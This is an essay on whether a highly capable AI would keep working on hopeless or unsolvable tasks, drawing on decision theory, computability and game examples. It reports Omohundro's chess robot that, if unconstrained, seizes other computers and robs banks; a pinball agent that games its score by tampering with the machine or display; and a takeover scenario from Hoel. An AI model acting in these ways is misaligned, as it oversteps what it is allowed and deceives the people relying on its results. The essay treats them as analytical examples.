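# Would a capable AI spend resources on games and problems it cannot solve?

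## The question and the argument behind it

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how a very capable AI system would treat a task it cannot complete. Some expect it to recognise that trying is futile and put its time, energy and computing power elsewhere. Others reply that a system's objectives determine what it spends resources on, and that difficulty only changes the resources needed and the chance of success. Much of the disagreement is older than AI and concerns when a rational agent has reason to try at all.

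Suppose someone asks an AI far more capable than any person to find a perfect strategy for chess, one that picks, in every position, a move that secures the best result the position allows. Such a strategy exists, because the rules end every game after a finite number of moves, but nobody has found it. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described the obvious method, which is to follow every line of play to its end and work backwards. He estimated that there are about 10^120 lines, so a machine that checked a million of them a second would need far more than 10^90 years.

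The system has options besides starting or refusing. It could run the search until someone switches it off, or answer that the job is out of reach. It could build a very strong player that falls short of perfect, or extend the existing databases of perfect endgame play, which cover positions with up to seven pieces. It could also look for a proof that skips most of the lines of play, or get more computers first.

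Whether an AI would spend resources looking for a perfect strategy for a game depends on why it wants the strategy. A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. One system might value a perfect strategy for its own sake, while another might want it only because a customer will pay on delivery. Both would work in the same way until the customer offered to pay without receiving the strategy. The second system would then have no reason to continue.

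To compare options, an agent needs some measure of how much it values each outcome. Economists call this measure a utility function, and the talk *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) introduces it with a chess machine that also has to play checkers, and so has to weigh one game against the other. The *expected utility* of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. The *opportunity cost* of an option is the value of the best other use of the same resources. For a year of work on chess, let V be the value of a perfect strategy, p the chance of finding one, F the value of whatever a failed year leaves behind, and W the value of the best other use of the year. The attempt is worth making when

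p × V + (1 − p) × F > W

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 1,000,000, W is 10, and F is zero. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than 1 in 100,000. At one in a billion, its expected utility is 0.001, so the system should do something else. But if a failed year would still produce faster search methods worth 15, F is 15 and the attempt is clearly better than the alternative, even though it will almost certainly fail. If F is zero but the system has nothing else worth doing, W is also zero, and any chance of success is enough.

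### The argument

No single author seems to have set out in full the argument that a capable system would leave such tasks alone. A reconstruction from several sources has three premises:

1. A capable agent can tell which tasks are beyond it.
2. Effort on such a task yields nothing the agent values.
3. A rational agent does not spend resources for nothing it values.

So a capable, rational agent will not spend resources on tasks that are beyond it.

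Work on the limits of intelligence supports premise 1. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point to tasks with a provable ceiling, where even unlimited cognitive ability brings little improvement. Their standard example is weather forecasting. Beyond about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. An agent that can follow this calculation can see that it should not promise to predict the thirteenth bounce. But a few provable ceilings are not enough to establish premise 1. Shannon's figure is for one method of solving chess, and nobody has shown that every method must be as slow. A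 careful system might conclude only that it sees no way to solve chess, and reaching even that conclusion might take a good deal of effort.

Premise 2 resembles an earlier idea in game design. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, 2016) reports the designer Raph Koster's view that a game is fun only while the player learns from it, so neither a trivial game nor an impossible one is worth playing. Koster's reason is narrower than premise 2, though. He rejects impossible games because they teach nothing, so a game that nobody can win would still meet his standard if it kept teaching the player something.

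Premise 3 is close to the resource balance principle in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). A rational system divides its resources so that the last unit given to each activity adds the same amount of expected utility. If an hour of computing adds 0.001 when spent on chess and 10 when spent on something else, the system gains by moving the hour, and it keeps moving hours until the returns are equal or chess gets none. Omohundro expects advanced systems to make "every joule of energy, every atom, every bit of storage" count, so they would be the least likely to continue a search that gains them nothing.

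### The reply

People who reject the conclusion can accept premise 3 as it stands. They reply that an agent's objectives determine what it values, and that difficulty affects its decision only through the chance of success and the resources an attempt would use. In the inequality above, a harder task means a smaller p or a larger W, while V and F stay the same. (An objective could reward difficulty itself, but the value would still come from the objective.) So to predict whether a very capable system will work on a hopeless task, one also has to know its objectives and what else it could be doing.

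Bostrom (2012) supplies the main step in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal, and he bases the orthogonality thesis on this. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. One of his examples is an agent whose only goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. The agent can never finish, because pi has no last decimal, but each new digit gives it more of what it values, so premise 2 is false of this agent. The chess system could have a similar goal. If it values each position it solves, the fact that it will never solve them all is no reason to stop at any particular one.

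Omohundro's main example also shows that his efficiency principle governs how an AI uses resources for a goal, but does not limit the total it spends on that goal. The example is a chess robot, which Omohundro (2008) had used before. In the 2013 version, the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot improves its search algorithms to avoid wasting computing time, but it also tries to get more computers, and more money for chess books and tutors. If nothing in its goals forbids it, it breaks into other machines and robs banks.

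Bostrom gives a more extreme example of spending resources for almost no return. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep counting them after it has made them. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent has reason to continue as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. W is zero in this situation. But Bostrom also allows that a superintelligence with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because the expected benefit doesn't justify the resources required.

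The two sides therefore agree that an agent will not attempt a task if its objective rewards only a finished result, the agent gives success a probability of zero, the attempt would leave nothing useful behind, and the agent has anything better to do. They disagree about how many capable systems would meet these conditions. The argument works only if premise 2 holds in general, and premise 2 is the weakest of the three because it is a claim about goals that premises 1 and 3 do not support.

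### Hopeless, pointless, or not the easiest way

The 1983 film *WarGames* has a popular version of the argument. A military computer plays tic-tac-toe against itself, draws every game, runs through its plans for nuclear war, finds that nobody wins any of them, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". It then asks for a game of chess. The scene leaves open why the machine stops. It might have found that it cannot win, see no value in playing, or have something better to do. People who predict that an AI would not bother with impossible tasks often treat these three different predictions as one.

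Calling a task hopeless is a claim about the odds of success and the resources required, so an agent can give up on the task and still want the result very much. Tom Griffiths, a Princeton University professor who studies how rational agents should act with limited cognitive resources, argues that a superintelligent observer who saw that humans had not found a cure for cancer would be wrong to infer that they were not interested, because what they lack is the ability. Similarly, a system that stops searching for a perfect chess strategy may resume if someone finds a faster method.

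Tic-tac-toe between adults is the reverse case. Any adult can learn to play it perfectly, so most adults see no point in it. Yet Isaksen and colleagues note that an adult playing with a child may draw or even lose on purpose to keep the child interested and learning. The game is still just as easy, but it now has instrumental value for the adult because the adult cares about the child.

Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would find futile work pointless, or would have outgrown play, needs to explain why it would come to see things that way. Human boredom is a doubtful model, because an agent that did not value novelty would have no obvious reason to tire of the same failed search. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opposes the idea that AIs would inevitably value novelty and variety. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses a comparison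 to answer the suspicion that an agent too dim to notice that its goal is pointless must be dim in general. In it, aliens offer a superintelligence an enormous payment to bring about an outcome it does not care about. An agent that wanted the outcome for itself could do the job at least as well as the paid one. If the comparison holds, caring about a strange goal need not make an agent worse at reaching it.

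An agent may also pass over a task that is neither hopeless nor pointless because something easier is at least as rewarding. A commenter in the online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives a minimal example in which an agent has two actions. One leads into an environment so chaotic that nobody can predict it even one step ahead, and the other gives the maximum reward at once. The agent learns to take the reward every time and never has to find out whether it could have coped with the chaos.

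The commenter's pinball example goes further. Skilled players can already get huge scores by keeping the ball in the predictable parts of the table, so a high score is achievable, and the agent is assumed to want one. But the commenter argues that someone who really had to maximise the score would look for ways around the game, such as paying a professional, steering the ball with magnets, opening the back and switching on the operator mode, or gluing false numbers over the display. The "Lebowski theorem", a joke that *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* traces to a tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, extends this to any task harder than tampering with the reward itself.

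None of these agents is doing the task, so they look alike from outside. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make them return to it. An agent that had judged the task hopeless would return if given a better algorithm, but one that saw no value in the result would not. The agent that cheats at pinball would return if the shortcut were closed and honest play were the best option left.

### Who picks the task, and what kind of claim this is

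All of this assumes that the agent can decide whether to play, and many systems cannot. Isaksen and colleagues ask whether a superintelligence would choose to play games, and they contrast it with today's chess computers, which have no choice. In one known seven-piece endgame position, one side can force mate in 549 moves if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No ordinary engine plays this position correctly without looking up the answer in a database. An engine without the database will still search for as long as its settings allow and return a move. It spends resources on a problem it cannot solve, but this is not evidence of what it values, because its program contains no option to decline.

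Many systems would fall between the engine and a free agent. A user may assign the chess problem and let the system decide how long to search, which partial results to hand over and when to report failure. Designers may also assign a goal and let the system choose its tasks. Isaksen and colleagues imagine programmers who give a superintelligence a utility function that makes it want to play games. It would then choose each game to serve a goal it did not choose. A system whose goal is to help the person who asks may also revise the task itself. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* remarks that people would ask a cooperative question-answering system for plans rather than for predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would find plans that do not depend on such predictions. The chess system might likewise ask why the user wants a perfect strategy and learn that a very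 strong player would be enough.

The argument also shifts from "should" to "would". Premise 3 states a standard that an agent has to meet to count as rational, but the conclusion is a prediction about what a capable system will do. The conclusion follows only with the added premise that capable systems meet the standard.

Omohundro argues that any irrationality in a system is an opportunity for it to improve, so a system that can redesign itself should become more rational as its resources grow. Bostrom is more guarded. He takes intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he separates this from rationality in any richer sense. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. That preference may well be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom also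 doubts that agents will correct every inconsistency in their beliefs. In theory, someone could exploit an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent by offering it a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but an agent that is never offered such bets loses little by staying as it is. A habit of working on hopeless problems could persist for the same reason where it wastes few resources.

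## What can make a game or problem unsolvable

The argument works only if a capable agent recognises the tasks it cannot solve (premise 1) and gains nothing it values from working on them (premise 2). Whether either premise holds depends on why the agent cannot solve the task. A proof may rule out success, the known methods may take too long, or a good opponent may be able to stop the agent from winning. People call a task unsolvable in all of these cases, but the agent's chance of success and its gains from trying can be very different.

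### Tasks that a proof rules out

The 15-puzzle is a square frame holding 15 numbered tiles and one tile-sized gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers run in order and the gap is in the bottom right corner. The American puzzle maker Sam Loyd offered $1,000 to anyone who could solve it from a position in which only the 14 and the 15 were swapped. Mathematicians had proved more than a decade earlier that this was impossible.

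Colouring the squares like a chessboard shows why no sequence of moves, however long, can solve Loyd's version of the 15 puzzle. Every move swaps the gap with a neighbouring tile, so it takes the gap to a square of the other colour. The gap must finish in the corner where it started, so the player must make an even number of swaps. But the solution requires exchanging only the 14 and the 15, which is a single swap, and no rearrangement can result from both an odd and an even number of swaps. The online reference work MathWorld credits this result to Johnson in 1879. It credits Story, in the same year, with the proof that a player can reach every arrangement that needs an even number of swaps.

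Anyone who knows the proof can check a starting position in a minute or two. With the gap in the corner, they count how many of the 105 pairs of tiles have the larger number first. If the count is odd, the puzzle has no solution. A player who did not know the proof might have to slide the tiles through all of the roughly ten trillion reachable positions before being sure that none was the right one. Some river-crossing puzzles that researchers have given to language models can also be proved unsolvable, because the boat is too small for any plan to work.

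Premise 1 is at its strongest here, because a proof justifies giving success a probability of exactly zero. Few hard tasks come with one.

### Undecidable and unsolved problems

The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program, run on a given input, will ever finish. The answer is often obvious, but no program can get it right every time. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program C that runs H to predict whether C itself will finish, then does the opposite. If H predicts that C will finish, C loops forever, and if H predicts that it won't, C stops. H is wrong about C either way, so a program that is always right cannot exist.

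The name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s, but the result goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936). Mathematicians had wanted a method for deciding whether any given statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, has a proof. Turing used an argument closely related to the halting result to prove that no general method works for every statement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Turing Machines*).

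This limits premise 1. An agent can look for a proof by listing possible proofs in order of length and checking each one. The search ends if the statement has a proof and otherwise goes on forever. By Turing's result, no method can determine in every case which will happen. So no agent that works by computation, however capable, can have a reliable test for every hopeless search.

The limit applies to the whole class of problems, but individual cases may still be solvable. For example, a program called the T2 Temporal Prover can prove that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish. Another example is the Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n internal states and two symbols can take on a blank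 tape and still stop. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem for these machines. Any machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, and it is written in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

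Members of the project also wrote specialised programs called deciders. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) explains that each decider recognises a particular kind of machine that never stops, and outputs HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. An agent could sort its tasks in the same way, dismissing those it can prove hopeless and marking the rest as unknown. This is a much weaker ability than premise 1 requires, because the agent would still give many hopeless tasks some chance of success.

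The Busy Beaver value S(5) was an open problem until July 2024, when an online group found it after two years of organised work. Nobody had found a new Busy Beaver value in more than 40 years. Repeated failure is some evidence that a problem is out of reach, but it may also mean that too few people have tried or that they have used the wrong methods.

Undecidability also occurs in games that people play for fun. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) showed how to build a Turing machine out of cards in the trading card game Magic: The Gathering. Using tournament-legal decks and no element of chance, they constructed a position in which the first player wins if and only if the machine halts, so no program can determine who will win every game of this kind. But the rules force every remaining move, so neither player has a decision to make. An agent in that position might be unable to predict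 the result and still have no reason to spend effort predicting it.

### Problems that take too long

There is a general method for solving the halting problem on a real computer. The computer's memory is finite, so a program running without outside input must eventually either stop or return the whole machine to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. One can run the program until one of these happens. But the computer scientist Marvin Minsky pointed out that a machine with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits. The problem is therefore *intractable*, meaning that it can be solved in principle but only with more time or computing power than is available.

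No method so far makes perfect play in chess tractable. Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 lines of play by assuming a game of 40 pairs of moves, with about 30 legal moves in a typical position and so roughly 1,000 combinations of a White move and a Black reply. But many lines lead to the same position, and he put the number of possible positions at only about 10^43. A machine that dealt with each position once, at a million a second, would need about 3 × 10^29 years. That is still hopeless, but changing the method alone makes the time more than 10^60 times shorter than searching every line at the same speed. An agent that judged the task by the first method would be right that it could not finish, but it would vastly overestimate the time needed.

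Ramsey numbers are another standard example. Six people is the smallest group that must include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. The Ramsey number for five is the size of the smallest group that must include five mutual acquaintances or five mutual strangers. By 2024 mathematicians had narrowed it to between 43 and 46. Testing 43 by brute force would require checking every possible pattern of acquaintance among 43 people. They form 903 pairs, so there are 2^903 patterns, or about 10^272.

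The mathematician Paul Erdős imagined aliens who threaten to destroy the Earth unless people find the Ramsey number for five within a year. He thought the best minds and fastest computers could probably do it. If the aliens asked for the Ramsey number for six, he said, the only choice would be to attack them first.

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Ten cities can be visited in about 3.6 million orders, and fifteen in more than a trillion. The problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found a method for any NP-hard problem that stays fast on all cases as the problem grows. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so an agent could not rule one out.

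### Ways round a hard problem

The writer Gwern Branwen wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI* against the claim that intractable problems will keep AI systems from achieving much more than people do. Results about complexity mostly concern exact answers, in the worst case, for problems in their most general form. An agent that can do without any of these may get most of what it wants. Branwen lists seven ways round, roughly in increasing order of practical importance:

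1. The obstacle may not apply. The proof may contain a mistake, assume an ordinary computer when a quantum one is available, or depend on an unproven conjecture.
2. Randomised methods can be faster, although they sometimes give a wrong answer or none. A few repeated runs can make an error less likely than a hardware fault.
3. Typical cases may be easier than the worst case. The sorting method quicksort has a poorer worst case than its rival merge sort, but it usually runs faster.
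4. A special case may be easier than the general problem. A program that only has to sort whole numbers can use shortcuts that would fail on other kinds of data.
5. An approximate answer may be good enough.
6. The agent may be able to change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can manage if someone puts lines or barcodes on the floor.
7. The agent may take up problems that people could never attempt. One neural network estimates where in the world a photograph was taken, at a scale no person would try.

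Branwen reports that researchers have solved the travelling salesman problem exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. On a journey of 10,000 kilometres, that is an error of less than five kilometres. Branwen notes that removing the last fraction of a percent can take enormous amounts of computing, so an agent that wanted a short route for some further purpose would usually be better off accepting a slightly longer one.

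He also points out that an agent can write faster code, build specialised chips or get more computers. How much this helps depends on how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. If each extra city doubled the work, a million times as much computing power would let the agent handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

A complexity theorist can accept everything on Branwen's list and still object that some problems stay hard in practice. Airlines put much effort into scheduling flights, for example, and they probably still don't find the best schedule. Approximation also has limits. In larger versions of the 15-puzzle, finding a solution is easy, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to be within a fixed number of moves of the shortest. A fast method can guarantee a solution no longer than a fixed multiple of the shortest, but that is a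 much looser standard.

Encryption is even harder to get around, because its designers choose problems that have no easy cases for an attacker to exploit. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need around 10^19 years to try them all. An approximate answer doesn't help, because with a good cipher, a key that is wrong by one bit turns the message into gibberish that doesn't show how close the guess was.

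Branwen answers that spies rarely need to break the cipher. The US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the mail to plant bugs in them, and has obtained keys through legal orders. These methods get the message without breaking the cipher, but they depend on the target leaving some other way in. People who guarded their devices well enough could keep a message secret even from a much more intelligent eavesdropper.

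### Predicting pinball and playing it

Chess and encryption are hard because they need so much computing. Heninger's example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* is meant to be hard because nobody can measure the starting position precisely enough. He simplifies the table to three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. The ball bounces between the disks, and the player tries to keep it there for as long as possible.

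Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap between disks, L, is 5 centimetres. Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles. The difference is at least d/R, and the bounce doubles it, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

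(2L/R) × d = 5d

Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so 12 bounces turn an error the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, into one of at least 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball was heading for the centre of a disk, the other would miss it.

Better instruments extend the prediction only slightly. If the launch is accurate to a millimetre, about two bounces can be predicted. Making it ten million times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds only ten more. Below that scale, quantum mechanics sets a limit, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that a superintelligence might predict the first eight bounces or so better than people can, but would soon reach the same limit.

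Critics accept Heninger's mathematics but reject his claim that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. Heninger himself describes how professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up a ramp that scores points and returns it. He admits that this makes for a dull game, and he suspects that some machines release extra balls to bring the chaos back. The critics conclude from the professionals' play that the 12-bounce limit on prediction does not limit the score, because the calculation describes a ball with nobody playing.

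They add that controlling a system can be much easier than predicting it. Suppose a player could measure the ball to within a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course with a magnet. On a fairly direct hit, the error would grow to about five millimetres before the next correction reduced it, and the ball could keep going indefinitely. Fast corrections can make up for poor predictions, and engineers already use them to control the unstable plasma in experimental fusion reactors. Branwen cites a prediction, which the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will control all unstable processes.

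The critics are right about pinball as a game, because people already play it well without predicting far ahead. Heninger's result still holds for an agent asked to predict where an untouched ball will be after 20 bounces, which it can't do reliably however much it thinks.

### Games with no winning line

Tic-tac-toe is predictable and easy to analyze, but it is a draw when both sides play correctly, so even the best player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. Many chess positions are worse, because one side loses whatever it does if the other plays well.

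In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Erik Hoel argues that "sometimes there is no path to victory, no matter how smart you are". In his chess example, an opponent a hundred times more intelligent than any person has only a king and pawns, and would lose even to an ordinary player with a full set of pieces. He thinks a head start of 30 seconds would probably be enough for a great human player to beat such an opponent at StarCraft, a strategy game in which both sides act at the same time. He then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent starts with very little and has to defeat everyone else. He argues that no strategy wins it consistently, and that a superintelligence would know this.

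Hoel's chess example is convincing but incomplete, because the outcome also depends on the opponent. Strong players often start without their queen against beginners and still win, because beginners make mistakes. In a lost position, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so the theory of perfect play can't help a player choose among them. But some moves are harder for a fallible opponent to answer correctly, so thinking about which to play can still help.

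The argument is much weaker for the world than for chess. A chess player can sometimes prove that a position is lost, but nobody has proved that Conquer the World is unwinnable. Hoel relies partly on chaos, and asks how an agent that cannot predict next week's weather could conquer anything. But if the world is that unpredictable, the agent cannot be certain that it will lose either. One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective replied that a good plan might work whatever the weather. Another replied that people might hand their decisions over to AI systems, in which case the agent would not start from a weak position.

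The first reader still agreed with Hoel that there was little to fear, for a reason close to premise 3. The reader argued that staying alive is much easier than ruling the world and brings most of the benefits, so an AI would have no reason to spend the resources or take the risk. This assumes that the AI mainly wants to survive. An AI whose goals required controlling the world might still think it worth trying, even with a low chance of success.

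### Solving a game and playing it well

A solved game is one for which someone has worked out the result of perfect play, sometimes without knowing which moves achieve it. In Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board, a short argument shows that the first player can always win. Hex cannot end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, because an extra piece never hurts its owner. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The argument doesn't show which moves win, so someone who knows it may still play badly.

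Checkers is solved in a more useful sense. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta announced that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and that their program could secure at least a draw from the starting position. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but the proof took only about 10^14 calculations because the team could skip positions that good play would avoid. People know the best move in every tic-tac-toe position.

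Nobody has solved chess in even the weakest of these senses, yet machines play it far better than people. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's highest rating, about 2882, with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The standard rating formula gives the program an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. If no game were drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Go is similar. Working out the winner from an arbitrary position may be beyond any computer that anyone could build, but a program only has to find better moves than its opponent.

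This is a serious problem for premise 2. An agent can be right that it will never solve chess and still gain a great deal by working on it, because each improvement wins more games. The same applies outside games. Branwen suggests that a delivery company that removed the last one or two percent of waste from its routes would have a major advantage over its rivals, since its profit margin may be only a few percent of revenue. The company would benefit even if it never found the shortest route.

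The value of an unfinished attempt depends on both the task and the objective. A year spent looking for a perfect chess strategy would probably produce a stronger chess program, which is useful to an agent that wants to win games but not to one that wants only a proof. Guessing a 128-bit key for a year, at a trillion guesses a second, would almost certainly produce only a list of about 3 × 10^19 wrong keys, with more than 10^38 still to try.

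## When a rational agent stops trying

Someone guessing a 128-bit key can work out in advance how little each guess is worth. With most hard problems, an agent starts without knowing its chances, and every failure changes its estimate. So as it works, it has to keep deciding whether to put a little more effort into the problem or do something else.

### The value of computation

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed applying decision theory to a machine's own reasoning, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in *Principles of Metareasoning*. They treat thinking as an action. Its value, called the *value of computation*, is the expected gain from thinking further before acting, minus the loss from the time and computing resources used.

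Suppose a chess player has found a move with an expected score of 0.6 points. She believes that five more minutes of thought would give her a 10% chance of finding a better one, worth 0.9. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If having five fewer minutes on her clock would lower her expected score later in the game by 0.02, she should keep thinking. If it would lower it by 0.05, she should move. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of a book by Russell and Wefald, lists two kinds of computation that are not worth doing: those whose gain does not justify the time they take, and those that cannot make a difference. For example, a player with only one legal move gains nothing by thinking about whether to play it.

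If only a finished solution has any value, this becomes a simple stopping rule. The agent should continue while

chance that the next unit of effort succeeds × value of success > cost of that unit

An agent with no other use for its resources may give up almost nothing by continuing to try. Effort already spent matters only as evidence of whether more effort would succeed, so an agent that has failed for a year has no more reason to continue than one that has just learned the same facts from somebody else.

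### Learning from failure

Suppose an agent gives a probability q = 0.5 that a problem is solvable. If it is, each unit of effort has the same small chance of producing the solution, λ = 0.05, however long the agent has already tried. A search that depends on having a lucky idea might work like this. The probability of failing n times in a row is then about e^(−λn) if the problem is solvable, and 1 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next unit succeeds after n failures is

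qλe^(−λn) / (1 − q + qe^(−λn))

This chance starts at 2.5% and falls with every failure, because each failure makes it more likely that the problem has no solution. If a solution is worth 100 times as much as a unit of effort, the agent should stop when the chance drops to 1%, after about 28 units. If a solution is worth 1,000 times as much, the agent should stop at 0.1%, after about 78 units. So a solution worth ten times as much justifies less than three times the effort. If a solution is worth less than 40 units of effort, the agent should not start.

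The agent can stop without concluding that the problem is unsolvable. When it gives up on a solution worth 100, it still thinks there is a 20% chance that one exists, and if one does exist, the agent had a one in four chance of quitting before finding it. So a rational agent can stop without satisfying premise 1, which requires it to recognise the tasks it cannot complete. But the same rational agent spends about 28 units on every unsolvable problem of this kind, because it cannot tell at the start which problems are unsolvable.

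A failed attempt can make the next one more likely to succeed. Suppose an archivist is looking for a letter that may be lost. She thinks there is a 1/2 probability that it is in one of 100 boxes, each equally likely to hold it. After she opens 50 empty boxes, the probability that the letter is in the boxes has fallen to 1/3. But only 50 boxes remain, so the chance of finding it in the next one has risen from 0.5% to 0.67%. By the last box, it is nearly 1%. If she had a good reason to start, she has a better reason to continue until she has opened every box.

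Guessing a key is the same kind of search. Each wrong guess makes the next one slightly more likely to be right, but by far too little to matter. So a long run of failures doesn't by itself show that an agent should have stopped. It also matters whether the agent expected any success to come early.

The archivist's search also shows a weakness in the stopping rule. Suppose opening a box takes one unit of effort and the letter is worth 180 units. The first box has an expected value of only 0.005 × 180 = 0.9, so an agent that looked one box ahead would never start. But the whole search has a 50% chance of finding the letter, so its expected value is 90. It takes about 50 units of effort if the letter is there and 100 if it is not, or about 75 on average. The search is therefore worth making, but the agent has to compare whole plans to see this.

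### Deciding how long to think

Comparing whole plans takes time and computation, so the agent also has to decide whether the comparison is worth making. That decision takes time and computation too, as does deciding whether to make it, and so on without end. An agent that tried to justify every step of its reasoning would never get to the problem. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes choosing computations optimally as itself computationally intractable.

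The usual reply is that the agent only needs a good enough rule that takes little effort to apply, and doesn't have to justify the rule each time. Looking one step ahead is one such rule. It works well when the chances of success fall steadily, as in the search for a lucky idea, but it fails for the archivist.

An agent can also learn a rule beforehand and use it on many problems, which spreads out the effort of learning it. *Learning to Select Computations* presents a method for this called Bayesian metalevel policy search. Information is worth at least what it would be worth if the agent had to act on it immediately, and at most what knowing everything relevant would be worth. For the archivist's first box, these limits are 0.9 and 90, before subtracting the effort of getting the information. The method learns where between the limits to put its estimate.

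Another reply is to rely on past performance. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes an agent that uses incomplete information about how well its methods usually do to control how much effort it gives a problem before acting or turning to another one. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, propose starting with a quick estimate of what a task needs and doing more only when the result fails a check.

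The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used one to test five AI systems on 68 open mathematical conjectures, most of them from Paul Erdős. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs. It could work on each one until it succeeded, spent $300 or used up 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the five systems, resolved two conjectures and reached the $300 limit on the other 66. The remaining four systems resolved none.

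Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It resolved three more conjectures, but none of those solutions would have fit within the original $300 limit. The first run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture resolved. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the later ones cost nearly $70,000 for each additional conjecture resolved. Whether the experimenters should have stopped at $300 depends on what a solution was worth to them.

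Under each of these replies, the agent escapes the regress by accepting that it will sometimes stop too early or too late. A more capable agent can use better rules, but it still faces the problem because it also has more plans to compare.

### When nobody knows whether a solution exists

The examples so far assumed a probability that the problem was solvable. In practice the agent has to estimate that probability, and it can rarely be certain either way. The halting problem rules out a general test for solvability. Even in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where a system may either prove or disprove a conjecture, the axioms that Lean uses might be too weak to do either, which would make the task impossible. In a related set of open problems, the task is to find a particular mathematical object, such as a graph or a polynomial. Its makers estimate that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution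 of the required kind. An agent that picked one at random would start with a q of between 0.6 and 0.9 and might never learn whether the problem was solvable.

Failed attempts lower this probability slowly if success depends partly on luck. Astra resolved two of the Erdős conjectures, each in only one of three attempts. Suppose it has a one in three chance per attempt of resolving any conjecture within its reach, and a given conjecture has an even chance of being within reach. After three failures, the chance that the conjecture is within reach is still 23%, and after five it is 12%. Astra failed in all of its 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures, but it tried each only two to five times. It could probably resolve a few of them with more attempts.

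Another OpenAI system, GPT-5.4, made 11 attempts at a problem that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had worked on for nearly 20 years. It succeeded once, according to The News International's *AI cracks two-decade-old math problem, shocks mathematician*. A system that stopped after two or three failures would probably have missed the solution.

An agent may also be trying to prove the wrong answer to a solvable problem. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether an infinite network, coloured so that linked points differ, could need infinitely many colours even though every finite part of it was very close to needing only two. They suspected that such networks existed however strictly one defined "very close". Astra proved that with a strict enough definition, three colours are always enough. Anyone trying to build such a network under that definition was bound to fail, but could have succeeded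 by looking for a proof that none existed.

An agent that does not know which of two answers is right can split its time equally between them, and it will need at most twice as long as if it had known. Likewise, an agent with ten plausible methods and no way to choose can rotate among them, giving each equal time, and it will take at most about ten times as long as the best method would have taken alone.

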